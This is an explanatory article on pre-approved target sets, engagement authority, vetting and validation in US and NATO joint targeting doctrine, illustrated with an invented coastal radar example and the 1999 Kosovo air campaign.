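# Pre-approved target sets and engagement authorities in US and NATO joint targeting doctrine

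## How joint targeting works and where approvals are given

Joint targeting is the procedure armed forces use to choose what to act against, match a weapon or other means to it, and check the result. "Joint" means that more than one service takes part, so that aircraft, ships, ground units and cyber units work from one set of priorities. The United States and NATO each set out the procedure in doctrine, the written guidance on how their forces should operate. The American text is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60*, or JP 3-60. As of June 2026, its newest public edition was from September 2018. NATO's text is *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), or AJP-3.9. The two texts are very similar, and NATO uses the American method for estimating harm to civilians rather than one of its own.

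Both systems have several levels of approval for using force. Political leaders approve types of target and the rules for attacking them. Staffs then check individual targets, a commander approves a list of them, and a commander with delegated authority orders the strike. Some of these decisions may be made long before the strike, by people who don't know of the specific building or vehicle it destroys.

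### Targets, commanders and lawyers

The 2018 American edition defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and is being considered for engagement or other action. It may be a facility, an individual, a piece of equipment, an organisation or something virtual, such as an online account. NATO's wider definition covers any area, structure, object, person or group against which a force can use lethal or non-lethal means to produce a physical or psychological effect, including changed attitudes. The United States entered a reservation to the 2021 NATO edition on this point, giving formal notice that it does not accept that part of the text. Germany objected that the edition was too narrow, because it read the edition as limiting targets to the adversary. It keeps to the older understanding, in which a target can come from any of the actors that the commander's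 plan addresses.

Because these definitions are so broad, calling something a target does not give permission to attack it. NATO stated in 2021 that forces must assess the legality of any engagement beforehand, and that a target they may lawfully address with leaflets or broadcasts may not be lawful to bomb.

The joint force commander, whose NATO counterpart is the Commander Joint Task Force, leads the whole combined force. The commanders of its air, land, maritime and special operations components report to this officer, who sets the objectives, decides which targets matter most and determines what the components may do to them. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2018 edition, the joint force commander is also ultimately responsible for validation, the decision that a target serves the commander's objectives and complies with the law and the rules of engagement, but may delegate the work.

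Rules of engagement are orders from higher authority stating when, where and against whom troops may use force. In NATO, the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political decision-making body, approves them. Targeting guidance may be stricter than the law, for policy or other reasons, but never looser. Legal advisers tell the commander what the law and these orders allow, but they do not give approval. Under the 2021 edition of NATO's targeting doctrine, commanders are responsible for targeting, and legal advisers should be involved from the beginning and are expected to ask for specific intelligence when they need it.

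Three rules from the law of armed conflict (NATO's term) or law of war (the US term) recur at every stage. Distinction requires a force to direct attacks only at combatants, military objectives, and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions require the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose means and methods that avoid or minimize civilian harm. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, with the information reasonably available at the time. NATO also lists humanity, which forbids unnecessary suffering, and military necessity, which limits force to what is needed to make the enemy submit and does not excuse breaking the other rules.

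When the staff cannot tell whether the enemy is using an object that normally serves civilians, the presumption in NATO's 2021 text is that the object is not contributing to military action. The United States rejected this presumption because, in its view, customary international law has no presumption of civilian status for persons or objects, and one might demand more certainty than combat allows. The disagreement hardly matters for a well-studied target, but it matters a good deal when a target appears suddenly and there is little information about it.

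### One radar through the six phases

Both texts describe targeting as a cycle of six phases. The order is more logical than chronological, since staffs may run several phases at once and return to earlier ones when circumstances change. An invented target, an early-warning radar that alerts the enemy's air defence to approaching aircraft, illustrates the sequence. The radar stands on a ridge above a small port, with a clinic a few hundred metres down the slope.

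In phase 1, the commander gives guidance based on an objective, such as letting friendly aircraft operate along the coast. A NATO commander then looks for target sets that suit the objective. A target set is a group of functionally related components, such as the enemy's air defence system, that the North Atlantic Council has approved in advance as a category forces may target. In NATO, this phase produces a targeting annex to the operation plan, which also records who holds engagement authority, the power to approve a strike. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2018 version, guidance from the President and the Secretary of Defense shapes the commander's own, and the phase produces targeting guidance that covers priorities, the actions that components may take against targets, and any delegation of the power to validate targets or approve the target list. At this stage, nobody has approved an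 attack on a particular radar within the air defence system.

In phase 2, target development, analysts work from the whole system down to the individual object. For an early-warning radar, they ask how the air defence system functions, what its early-warning radars contribute, what this radar adds to the others, and which parts it cannot work without, perhaps the antenna and a generator. American staffs collect the findings in an electronic target folder, along with operational and legal information, and put the radar on a list of candidates. The radar then goes before a validation board. In NATO, the task force commander or a delegate chairs the board, with support from operations, intelligence and legal staff.

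At the end of phase 2, a validated target goes on the joint target list or, if conditions apply to striking it, on the restricted target list. Our radar belongs on the restricted list because the board will allow a strike only at night, when the clinic is closed. The clinic goes on the no-strike list, which holds objects that law or policy protects.

In phase 3, staff match means to the target. The 2018 American edition divides this capabilities analysis into four steps. Staff first identify what is vulnerable about the radar, then pair each vulnerability with something that could exploit it, such as a missile against the antenna or jamming against the signal. Next, they discard pairings that are not feasible, for instance because the force has no authority to use lethal means in that country. Finally, they estimate the effects of the remaining pairings. This step includes the collateral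 damage estimate, a standardised forecast of harm to civilians and civilian objects. A heavy bomb on the ridge might reach the clinic, while a small one on the generator would not. In NATO doctrine, the phase produces a list of nominated targets and a draft of the joint prioritised target list.

In phase 4, the commander can approve, refuse or change the draft target list. (The American name for the list adds the word "integrated", which supplies the "I" in JIPTL.) In American practice the air component normally drafts the list, and the United States has recommended the same arrangement to NATO. NATO defines an approved list as a formal order to the components to engage the targets on it, but a listed target may still not be struck. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe a "cut line", an estimate of where in the order of priority the aircraft and weapons will run out, and even a target above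 the line can lose its place to a more urgent one. If the expected civilian harm exceeds the criteria set for the theatre, the Secretary of Defense or the President decides instead of the commander.

Phase 5 turns the list into missions. A squadron plans the route, timing and weapon for the radar, and then flies. The phase produces detailed orders and, if nothing intervenes, the strike. A minor difference is that the American edition has the components issue their tasking orders at the end of phase 4, while NATO counts them as a product of phase 5. More importantly, the force must still positively identify the target, which means being reasonably certain, from observation and analysis, that it is a valid military objective. American staffs also ask whether the radar still matters to the objective and whether it is still at the location recorded in the folder. For a planned target, these checks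 confirm decisions that others have already made, but they can also overturn them. If the crew finds that the enemy has abandoned the site and families from the port are sheltering in it, the law requires them to call off the attack, even though the site is on the list.

Assessment, phase 6, covers physical damage first, then whether the radar can still function, then the air defence system as a whole. A strike can destroy the antenna and still achieve very little if a neighbouring radar covers the gap. NATO calls for a judgement on the effects the commander wanted and on any unwanted effects, along with recommendations on striking again and on removing targets from the list. It also calls for a mechanism to track civilian casualties. The results feed into the next targeting cycle.

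The Council approved the target set and the rules of engagement without considering this particular radar. The other approvers (the board, the commander and the crew) all considered the radar itself, and they had time to do so because it stayed on its ridge. Many air-defence radars are mounted on trucks and can move before all three have considered them.

### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

Deliberate targeting is action against targets the force already knows and has validated. Scheduled targets have a set strike time. For on-call targets, the staff has planned the action but not the time, and the commander expects to locate the target soon enough to carry out the plan. Dynamic targeting is action in the current operations period, usually 24 hours, against targets the force found or selected too late for deliberate targeting. In the 2018 edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff divide these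 targets into two types. Unscheduled targets are already on the joint or restricted target list, but either nobody selected them for the current cycle or nobody expected them to be within reach. Unanticipated targets are on neither list.

NATO has a further category, combat engagement, which the 2021 edition of its doctrine defines as action against an adversary, outside self-defence, when the situation is too immediate for deliberate or dynamic targeting. An infantry company that runs into the radar's guard force, for example, fights without a target folder or board review, but the law of armed conflict and the Council's rules of engagement still apply. Self-defence is a separate category. Belgium objected to NATO's diagram of these categories because the box for the law of armed conflict did not extend far enough over the box for self-defence, where the law also applies.

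"Dynamic" describes how a strike relates to the planning timetable. Neither "dynamic" nor "deliberate" establishes whether anyone has examined the individual target or only approved the category it belongs to, and several combinations are possible. For example, staff plan an on-call target through the full deliberate targeting process, but the force will normally strike it by dynamic targeting.

| Situation | Deliberate or dynamic? | Has anyone validated this radar? | Has the Council approved its category? |
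|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radar, strike set for 03:00 | Deliberate (scheduled) | Yes, in advance | Yes |
| Mobile radar, strike planned, hour left open | Planned deliberately, normally struck dynamically (on-call) | Yes, in advance | Yes |
| Radar on a target list, left out of today's plan, then chosen after all | Dynamic (unscheduled) | Yes, in advance | Yes |
| Radar that nobody knew about | Dynamic (unanticipated) | Not in advance; the staff must do it now | Yes, if air defence is an approved target set |

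The last column hardly varies because the Council approves target sets for the operation as a whole. NATO's preface to the 2021 edition ties all joint targeting to approved target sets and rules of engagement, whatever the timetable. The targets differ in the third column, where the unknown radar is the only one that starts with nothing but the approval of its category.

Even when an unexpected target falls within an approved category, the 2021 edition of NATO's doctrine still calls for it to be developed, validated and prioritised. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standards of diligence to deliberate and dynamic targeting, though a dynamic target may not get the same level of detail. The intelligence must be sufficient to meet the operational and legal requirements for a strike. This standard sets no minimum time, so much depends on who applies it and under what pressure.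 The pressure is greatest for time-sensitive targets, which the commander has marked for immediate response. These too can be handled through either deliberate or dynamic targeting.

### The editions and what they bind

The Joint Chiefs issued an edition of JP 3-60 in 2002. The 2007 edition replaced the terms "planned" and "immediate" targeting with "deliberate" and "dynamic" targeting. New editions followed in January 2013 and September 2018. The 2018 edition retains some of the older language, as deliberate targeting still produces "planned targets".

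As of June 2026, the newest edition the public could read was the 2018 text. A Bloomberg News report carried by NDTV that month dates the two latest revisions to September 2024 and April 2026. The 2026 edition is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it. Earlier editions reached the internet, sometimes through Freedom of Information Act requests. Bloomberg's reporters saw the 2026 revisions and described new material on limiting civilian harm and a new chapter that covers artificial intelligence.

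It is harder to say how far the core procedure has changed. Indirect evidence comes from the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026), which announced a revision of the service's targeting doctrine on 1 May 2026. The revision incorporated changes from JP 3-60, including 50 revised definitions, and reinforced the view that dynamic targeting is a process, not a type of mission. With so many definitions revised, some of the 2018 edition's wording is probably out of date, even if the six phases are not.

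NATO first published its *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* in 2008. Edition A followed in 2016, and Edition B replaced it in November 2021. Edition B added definitions of target set, engagement authority, positive identification and validation, and dropped the word "vetting" because NATO considers vetting a national responsibility. No successor had appeared by mid-2026. The British government's page for *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting (AJP-3.9)* still offered Edition B in February of that year, and in June a standards catalogue listed the November 2021 version of STANAG 2524, the underlying NATO agreement, as the most current.

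None of these texts is law, and they differ in authority. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call JP 3-60 authoritative, meaning that commanders will follow it except when they judge that exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise. The commanders whom the doctrine constrains therefore also decide when to depart from it. NATO offers the 2021 edition as guidance. Member states have agreed to use it, subject to their reservations, and the United States has reserved the right to follow American doctrine in coalition targeting. Most of the key terms in the NATO edition, including "engagement authority" and "target set", are marked as applying only to that publication, and the United States refused to support terms that had not been through NATO's formal process of agreement. An American and a German officer in the same headquarters may therefore mean different things by "target" while each follows their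 own government's recorded position.

By contrast, the U.S. Air Force's *Support to Unit Level Targeting* (2026), an instruction that tells intelligence staff how to support targeting in individual units, states on its cover that compliance is mandatory. Rules of engagement are also binding because they are orders. JP 3-60 grants commanders some discretion to depart from it, but a commander who departs from the rules of engagement is disobeying a superior. The law of armed conflict binds all commanders, and none of them can waive it.

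The authority to strike comes from the plan and orders for a particular operation, not from doctrine. These documents name the approved target sets and the commanders who may approve an engagement, and governments seldom publish them. Published doctrine is good evidence of the normal route from an objective to a strike, but much weaker evidence of what happened in any given case. It has the least detail on fast strikes, because the services' detailed manual on the subject, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution.

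## How target sets are approved in advance

The targeting annex of a NATO operation plan lists the approved target sets. Staff draft them during planning, usually before any fighting, using the North Atlantic Council's guidance on the operation's purpose, desired outcome and limits.

### From a draft to the Council's approval

The joint task force that will run the operation proposes target sets based on its study of the adversary. The Joint Effects Branch at Supreme Headquarters Allied Powers Europe (SHAPE), NATO's strategic military headquarters, then drafts them. Under NATO's 2021 procedure, the draft goes for endorsement to the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, who heads SHAPE, and then to the Military Committee, made up of senior officers who represent the member states. The Council makes the final decision. Because NATO decides by consensus, one government can keep a set off the list.

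The approved list comes back down through the Military Committee. The Council can attach guidance, caveats and its own criteria for engagement, some of which may require the force to seek further approval. For example, the Council might approve transport as a target set but reserve any decision on bridges in the capital.

After the operation begins, the task force commander may propose adding target sets to the list, several times if necessary. Each new set goes to the Council through the same process.

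Staff may know a lot about individual facilities before any government has approved the target set they belong to. In peacetime, SHAPE's Strategic Targeting Board decides which countries or regions the staff should study, and analysts can prepare material on particular facilities there in case of a crisis. A power station can therefore have a detailed target folder when nobody has approved electric power as a target set, or any operation, and the folder itself does not authorise any action.

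### The sets in Annex B

Annex B of the 2021 edition lists 24 illustrative target sets for an operation against a state. When SHAPE submits sets to the Council, it must either follow these examples or define its own for that operation. The annex lists the examples alphabetically by abbreviation, but they fall into rough groups.

| Group | Target sets in Annex B |
|---|---|
| Armed forces and their equipment | Air defence forces; air forces and airfields; ground forces and facilities; naval forces and ports; space forces; missiles; weapons of mass destruction; military supply and storage; command, control, communication, computers and intelligence; cyberspace capabilities |
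| Economy and infrastructure | Electric power; petroleum industry; industry; transportation and lines of communication |
| Leaders | Military; political; economic; religious |
| Public and media | General public; adversary media; friendly or neutral media |
| Others | Militant and criminal forces; forces, groups and individuals defined by the rules of engagement; "special category" |

The general public is on the list because NATO's broad definition of a target covers people whose attitudes a force tries to change, for example with a broadcast warning civilians to stay off a road. The list doesn't specify which means a force may use against each set. Annex B sorts the sets by type without distinguishing military from civilian facilities, but states that forces may target a civilian facility only if it has lost its legal protection. The Council's approval of a set therefore doesn't by itself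 show whether forces may use leaflets or bombs, which depends on the rules of engagement and the law.

The sets also vary widely in scope. Air defence and electric power fit the functional definition well, but "general public" hardly does, and the annex does not explain "special category". Even a set that fits the definition may be very broad. Electric power, for example, could include anything from a national grid's control room to a transformer on a village street. The broader the set, the more choices the governments leave to their officers.

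### When the commander wants something else

Suppose the Council has approved air defence forces and air forces as target sets for the coastal operation in the previous section, but not electric power. Intelligence staff then discover that the bunker directing the enemy's radars gets its electricity from a power station beside the port. The commander wants to hit the power station.

SHAPE must convene the Strategic Targeting Board to consider such a request. The same board deals with targets that exceed the task force commander's authority, requests to strike restricted targets and requests to take something off the no-strike list. It can return a request to the unit that made it for more work or send it to a Target Clearance Board, which presents it to the Supreme Allied Commander for approval. The doctrine also allows approval at the Strategic Targeting Board, in line with the strategic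 guidance.

Read with other parts of the 2021 edition, this passage most plausibly means that the two boards screen requests and the Council decides on those that go beyond what it has approved. Taken alone, it suggests that the Supreme Allied Commander could approve the power station without consulting governments. But SHAPE has to submit unanticipated targets outside the approved sets for approval before it authorises any action, and NATO lists this among the Supreme Allied Commander's responsibilities to the Council. A potential time-sensitive target outside the approved sets needs the Council's approval before the commander can designate it as one. NATO does not say explicitly that the Council decides on an ordinary single target, so the plan for each operation should say who does.

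The commander could instead ask the Council to add electric power as a whole. Governments may find it easier to agree to one station, because they can see what they are agreeing to. Approving the whole set would save the commander from making another request for every substation that turns out to matter. Either request takes time, and the doctrine sets no deadline for an answer. The delay may be tolerable for a power station, but a missile launcher on a truck will probably have left before the answer arrives. Troops acting in self-defence or in close combat do not have to wait for approval.

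### The American counterpart

When the United States acts alone, the President and the Secretary of Defense decide whether to use force, without needing the agreement of an allied council. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff transmits their decision to the responsible commander in an execute order. That order and the rules of engagement set the limits of the operation. They can permit strikes on a category of target, prohibit them, or reserve the decision for Washington.

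Within those limits, the US doctrine that applied in 1999 makes the military commander responsible for approving individual targets and deciding their priority and sequence, following guidance from political leaders and higher headquarters, according to *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Political leaders may still intervene, because their decisions override doctrine.

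The rules of engagement also determine which people American troops may attack, on two bases. One is status. Under the standing rules of engagement, whose public text dates from 2005, an appropriate authority may declare a force hostile, and American troops may then attack its members without waiting for them to do anything threatening. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, the rules for American land forces provided for declaring Iraq's military and paramilitary forces hostile. A soldier in a declared force may be attacked even while asleep or driving a fuel truck. The law still protects medics, chaplains, and anyone who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight, and the attacker must still positively identify the target.

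Troops do not need a declaration to attack someone based on conduct. The conduct must be a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, which the standing rules define as the threat of an imminent use of force. The permission ends when the threat ends.

Suppose a patrol sees a man with a rifle at a roadside. Under a status-based rule, the patrol may attack him if he belongs to the declared force, even if his rifle is on his back. Under a conduct-based rule, his identity matters much less than whether he is about to shoot. Analysts may establish his membership months in advance, but only someone watching him can establish that he is a threat. If an analyst wrongly records him as a member, he can be exposed to attack until somebody corrects the file, whereas a patrol that misreads his movements endangers him only while it believes he is about to shoot.

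Civilians who take a direct part in hostilities complicate this division. They lose their protection because of their conduct, yet an attack on them need not be an act of self-defence. NATO acknowledges that the Geneva Conventions do not define direct participation and that member states interpret it differently, so it asks for a good-faith decision in each case. NATO also asks commanders, in its explanation of the principle of distinction, to give "due consideration" to such civilians. The United States entered a reservation, arguing that these civilians have forfeited protection from attack and that the law does not require a force to distinguish them from military objectives.

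Status is also harder to establish when an armed group has no uniforms or public membership roll. Analysts have to infer membership from what people do, such as carrying messages or storing weapons, so a status-based decision may rest on past conduct. NATO faced a version of this problem in Afghanistan, where the operation plan used the phrase "ROE defined forces". In a reservation to an earlier edition of NATO's targeting doctrine, one member state insisted that the mission could use force against "terrorists" as adversaries only under the conditions and definition in a particular rule of engagement. The 2021 list of target sets has an entry with almost the same name as the phrase in the Afghanistan plan. When the Council approves that set, the wording of the rules of engagement determines which people it covers.

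A hostile-force declaration identifies an enemy organisation, while a target set is defined by a function, such as supplying electricity. Washington could declare an enemy army hostile without deciding anything about the power stations that supply its bases. Before striking a station, the attacking force needs a separate finding that it is a lawful military objective, and must check whether its orders restrict attacks on the grid.

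### Kosovo, 1998 to 1999

NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia is the best-documented case of allied governments approving targets by category and then still arguing about individual ones. The campaign took place nine years before NATO first published its joint targeting doctrine, so it does not show how well the current procedure works, though many of the same pressures would apply today.

According to *Doctrines and Strategies of the Alliance*, on 13 October 1998 the Council authorised activation orders for air strikes, hoping the threat would make President Slobodan Milosevic withdraw his forces from Kosovo. On 22 March 1999, as the violence continued, the Council authorised NATO's Secretary General, Javier Solana, to order a phased air operation after consulting the allies. Solana instructed General Wesley Clark, the Supreme Allied Commander, to begin the operation, and the first strikes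 took place on 24 March.

Each phase worked much like a target set limited to a geographic area. Phase 1 covered air defences and command and control across Yugoslavia. Phase 2 added military targets in Kosovo and Yugoslav forces south of the 44th parallel, which runs south of Belgrade. Phase 3 would have extended the attacks to high-value military and security targets throughout the country. NATO moved to phase 2 on 27 March, but the Council never formally approved phase 3. The allies instead widened the campaign gradually, and at the Washington summit on 23 April their leaders agreed to add military industry, media and other strategic targets.

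The first list was short because the allies expected a short campaign. GAO found that NATO had approved only about 50 targets before the bombing, most of them air defences, and planned to hit them within two days. None was in downtown Belgrade, because the allies did not want to appear to be at war with the Yugoslav people. Senior American officers disagreed, and one told GAO that he would have immediately destroyed the Danube bridges and five or six headquarters in central Belgrade.

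When Milosevic did not give way, the force needed more targets, but the approval process limited how quickly it could get them. Governments wanted to examine individual sites for likely civilian harm and political sensitivity. Proposals often went to the American President and Secretary of Defense, to the Council and to some of the allies separately. GAO cites a count by the Center for Naval Analyses, which does research for the US Navy, of 778 fixed targets that the commanding general had approved. Of these, 495 (about 64 percent) also needed higher-level approval. The extra review often took two weeks, and more than 150 targets were still awaiting approval when the campaign ended after 78 days. Some approvals were withdrawn, and commanders had to call off missions when the aircraft were already on their way.

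Later in the campaign the commanding general received authority to approve mobile targets himself, along with fixed targets where the staff expected fewer than 20 civilian casualties. His authority had previously depended largely on which targets governments had cleared, but now it also depended on how much harm to civilians the staff expected.

Some allies were cautious because they worried about punishing civilians or about the cost of rebuilding what they bombed, and others because they feared losing public support at home. GAO describes one unnamed country with historic and religious ties to the Serbs, and another whose coalition government included a party that wanted the bombing to stop. One new member feared that Yugoslavia would retaliate against an ethnically related minority there. Congress was also divided. On 23 March the Senate voted 58 to 41 to authorise the air operation, but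 the same resolution failed in the House of Representatives on 28 April in a 213 to 213 tie.

*Assumptions Fall in Kosovo*, an article in Air and Space Forces Magazine, cites a New York Times report that lawyers in London checked that every target was military. The article also says that representatives of 19 nations voted on everything, including targets. That wording is loose, because NATO decides by consensus, which gives a doubtful government more leverage than a vote would.

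The best argument for approving whole target sets comes from an attack on an oil refinery. Planners identified several targets that, if all were hit, would stop production, but higher authorities approved only some of them. Aircraft hit those, and the refinery kept part of its capacity. Reviewers who examine one building at a time can easily miss what it contributes to a system. But a government that has approved "petroleum industry" in a single decision has no say over a storage tank beside a housing estate unless it reserves the right to decide on such targets individually.

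How much the reviews hampered the campaign is hard to judge. Some senior officials told GAO that the campaign lasted two or three times as long as it would have under American doctrine, and others thought that it did more damage to Yugoslavia as a result. Both groups were comparing it with a hypothetical campaign. GAO's auditors interviewed more than 50 leaders of the operation from American commands and NATO's air operations centre, but they examined only American doctrine, so their report covers the allied governments' reasoning much less. The auditors also blamed unclear objectives and the decision to rule out ground troops, so the delay caused by target approval alone is difficult to isolate. The realistic alternative to a slow campaign may also have been no campaign, since some of the officials doubted that it would have started at all if certain allies had expected it to last almost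 three months.

### A power station in an approved set

In the invented port example, suppose the Council now adds electric power to the approved sets, on condition that no strike disables a generating plant for more than a few days. Governments have then given political approval for the force to consider parts of the grid as targets, so the commander no longer has to ask whether electricity is off limits. The force must still assess whether attacking a particular plant is lawful, because NATO requires a legal assessment before any engagement, with no exception for objects in an approved set.

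Under the law of armed conflict, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances ruling at the time. No one can fully judge the second condition months ahead for a whole category of targets, because those circumstances don't exist yet.

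The station supplies both the bunker and the town, including the clinic on the hillside, so NATO calls it a dual-use facility. Under the 2021 doctrine, that label leaves the legal question open, since a dual-use facility "may, or may not, be a valid military objective". Germany objected that this is legally incorrect because a facility is dual-use only if the enemy uses it, or intends to use it, for a military purpose, which makes it a military objective by definition. The United States also recognizes no category between objects that are military objectives and those that are not. These positions affect when staff may call the station dual-use, but none removes the need for evidence of military use, and Germany and NATO both expect a proportionality test to follow.

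The staff therefore first check how the bunker is powered. If the station is its only power supply, the station contributes to air defence, and cutting the current would disable the radars. If the bunker has diesel generators that start within a minute, the station contributes less, and the advantage of attacking it may be close to nothing. An old folder that describes the station as the bunker's power supply would not show that the enemy installed generators last month. Failing to check is no excuse, because NATO expects those who carry out an attack to rely on the facts available to them and on those they should reasonably have obtained.

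If there are no generators and the station is a military objective, the next question is proportionality. A night strike on the turbine hall might kill a dozen workers. It would also stop the pumps that supply the town's water and leave the clinic without electricity for months. NATO warns that dual-use objects raise far more proportionality concerns than purely military ones, particularly because of long-lasting effects on civilians. The commander has to weigh this harm against the concrete advantage of blinding the radars, perhaps for the two nights that friendly aircraft need. Months without power and water looks excessive compared with two nights of safer flying, and the strike would break the Council's condition anyway.

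Precautions may lead to a better plan. The bunker might have its own line from the switchyard, and a small weapon could cut it where it crosses an empty field. This would give the commander the two nights, probably kill nobody and leave the town's lights on. The Council approved the line and the turbine hall as part of the same set, so the staff could not have used its approval to determine which attack was lawful.

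The station's status can also change quickly. If the enemy moves its controllers out of the bunker and the station serves no other military purpose, the station becomes a civilian object again, even though electric power remains an approved target set. Noticing that the controllers have left is part of the work on individual targets, which begins with checking the intelligence and leads to validation.

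## How individual targets are vetted and validated

After political leaders approve a category of targets, staff must still show that a particular object belongs to it, is where the records place it, and would be useful and lawful to attack. Much of the public detail comes from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), an instruction for official use that had become public by November of that year. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) highlights the instruction's bolded warning that, in extreme cases, carelessness at this stage can have "negative strategic repercussions for the United States and its allies". NATO's 2021 reference list includes an August 2018 version of the instruction, so some of the 2016 detail may be out of date.

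### Building the target folder

US and NATO staffs develop a target in three stages, called basic, intermediate and advanced. The enemy's radar-control bunker in the hypothetical port example would go through all three.

Basic target development establishes what the object is, where it is, what it does, why it matters and what it looks like. The US target folder records an identifying number, a name, a function code, a location and the date of the last update. Before creating a new record, analysts should search an imagery database to check whether the object already has one. Duplicates still occur, and the office responsible for the record must then keep the more accurate entry and delete the other.

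The coordinates in the American database mark only the approximate centre of a facility, and the folder must label them "for reference only". If they lie more than a nautical mile from the true centre, or do not fall on the facility, analysts must work out new ones. The Joint Chiefs of Staff rank five sources for the new coordinates, with a database of stereo images at the top.

In intermediate development, analysts explain how the target works and what would probably happen if the force struck it. For the bunker, they would identify the parts it needs to function, such as the radio links to the radars. They would also consider how the enemy might compensate, perhaps by moving the controllers to a reserve post. The folder must include nearby civilian concerns, its sources, and any intelligence that would be lost in the strike. Destroying a radio link, for example, would end any eavesdropping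 on it.

Advanced development provides what a crew needs to carry out the attack. Certified analysts measure the aimpoints, the exact points that weapons should hit, and record them to a thousandth of a second of arc, or about three centimetres of latitude. The true error is larger, so the measurement comes with a separate statement of accuracy. Other specialists match weapons to the aimpoints and estimate the harm to civilians. This work takes substantial resources, and the 2018 edition of JP 3-60 reserves the most detailed weapon calculations for targets that components have nominated or the commander has prioritised. NATO begins advanced development only after a crisis has been declared.

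The American joint force is responsible for the whole target folder, even when other organisations write parts of it. A regional command can pass the work to a task force. If both are short of analysts, the command can ask the Joint Staff to share the work among other commands and national agencies. NATO's main unit for this work is the Centralised Targeting Capacity at RAF Molesworth in England, which studies enemy systems and produces target folders. Member states contribute much of the intelligence and do most of the advanced work. NATO acknowledged in 2021 that it lacked some of the necessary software and relied on national capabilities to measure coordinates, choose weapons and estimate civilian harm.

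Basic development can be very quick for an obvious military object but takes longer when the target is complex or close to civilian buildings. The Joint Targeting School (2017), which trains American targeting staff, teaches that the study of enemy systems must begin well before operations and draw on whatever peacetime material exists. Starting early gives analysts time to be careful, but some of their information may be years old by the time a war begins.

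### Vetting and quality control

Vetting is a check on the intelligence about a target. In American practice, the joint force commander asks the intelligence agencies whether the staff have understood the target correctly. If the staff believe a bunker controls radars, for example, an agency might confirm this or reply that the controllers left last year and the site is now used for storage.

Vetting is optional in US joint doctrine under the 2018 edition of JP 3-60, even though that edition describes deliberate targeting as producing targets that are "properly vetted and validated" and validation as a test of candidates that have already been vetted. The Joint Chiefs of Staff intend vetting for targets that the commander considers at high risk of mischaracterisation, or that may serve both military and civilian purposes. They warn that vetting every target would overload the agencies and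 take analysts away from the difficult cases.

The most consistent reading is that every candidate must meet the command's own quality standards, while only some go to outside agencies for vetting. This is a sensible way to ration scarce analysts, but the commander has to recognise a target as doubtful before asking for help with it. A target that the command wrongly considers sound can therefore miss outside vetting.

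The agencies that vet a target also cannot veto it, so a commander who receives a sceptical reply can still go ahead if the target meets the other requirements. Under the 2018 edition, the agencies' replies clarify the risk and uncertainty about a target, but are "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike". The agencies therefore do not share responsibility for the attack, and a commander cannot substitute their approval for a decision.

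NATO leaves vetting to its member states, probably because most of the agencies able to do the work answer to national governments. An allied commander can ask the CIA or its French counterpart to review a target folder but cannot order it to. The 2021 edition of NATO's targeting doctrine dropped the term "vetting", but one passage still describes target lists as containing "vetted target intelligence".

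Intelligence staff lead NATO's own check, called quality control. They assess whether the information supporting a target is accurate and seek wider agreement among intelligence specialists about what the target and its parts do. They coordinate this check at least one level of command above the joint task force, which would normally mean SHAPE. Member states may also run their own checks before they nominate a target.

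Moving the check to a higher headquarters should help, because the reviewers did not propose the target and are under less pressure to fill the next day's list. But it does not guarantee independent evidence. If SHAPE's analysts use the same database as the task force's analysts, they may repeat the same mistake.

### The validation board

Validation determines whether a target belongs in the campaign. A bunker may match its target folder exactly and still fail validation, perhaps because friendly aircraft no longer need to fly along the nearby coast or because the rules of engagement forbid strikes in its district. A target can also pass validation on false information if a board correctly applies the law and the commander's objectives to a description of the wrong building.

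Doctrine causes some of the confusion between the two checks. NATO's definition of validation covers the accuracy and credibility of the sources behind a target, as well as objectives, law and rules of engagement. This overlaps with quality control, although operations staff lead validation and intelligence staff lead quality control. The 2016 American standards add another meaning: subject experts "validate" an entry in the intelligence database when they accept it as finished intelligence. An analyst who calls the bunker's record validated may mean only that experts have accepted the entry.

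In NATO, the Target Validation Board, chaired by the task force commander or a delegate, decides whether to validate a target. The targeting annex of the operation plan specifies who has authority to validate. The board may sit within the Joint Targeting Coordination Board, which brings together the headquarters and its air, land, maritime and other components. American commands use a target validation board "or similar body".

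Its members have to answer several questions about the bunker:

- Does attacking it serve the commander's objectives, and would it produce the effect the commander wants?
- Is it a lawful military objective, and would the proposed action comply with the rest of the applicable law?
- Do the rules of engagement and the commander's guidance allow it?
- Are the sources accurate and credible enough to support those answers?

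NATO's definition explicitly includes the last question. The American procedure addresses it mainly during target development and vetting, but the board can hardly answer the legal question without the same facts. At a NATO board, the intelligence staff's job is to summarise what they know about the target and how far they trust the sources. A good summary would include the weak points. If everything known about the bunker's function comes from one defector, the board needs to know that before it votes the target onto a list.

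NATO describes validation as two steps, in which the board finds the target valid and then places it on a target list, but neither step approves a strike.

### Legal advice and the gender adviser

A lawyer reviewing the bunker can use the target folder, which contains much of the material the board works from. The American staff judge advocate, the commander's senior military lawyer, advises on international and domestic law, host-nation agreements and the meaning of the rules of engagement. NATO gives its legal advisers a similar range of subjects and expects them to follow a target from discovery through validation to engagement.

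If a target folder describes a bunker as a command post but contains no evidence more recent than last winter, the lawyer reviewing it can ask for a new image or intercept, or advise that the evidence does not yet show a military objective. The lawyer can also point out that the rules of engagement allow a strike on the bunker but not on the office block above it. In a coalition, the lawyer's advice may depend on whose aircraft will attack, because member states interpret their obligations differently. NATO requires the commander to consider any caveats that national representatives raise.

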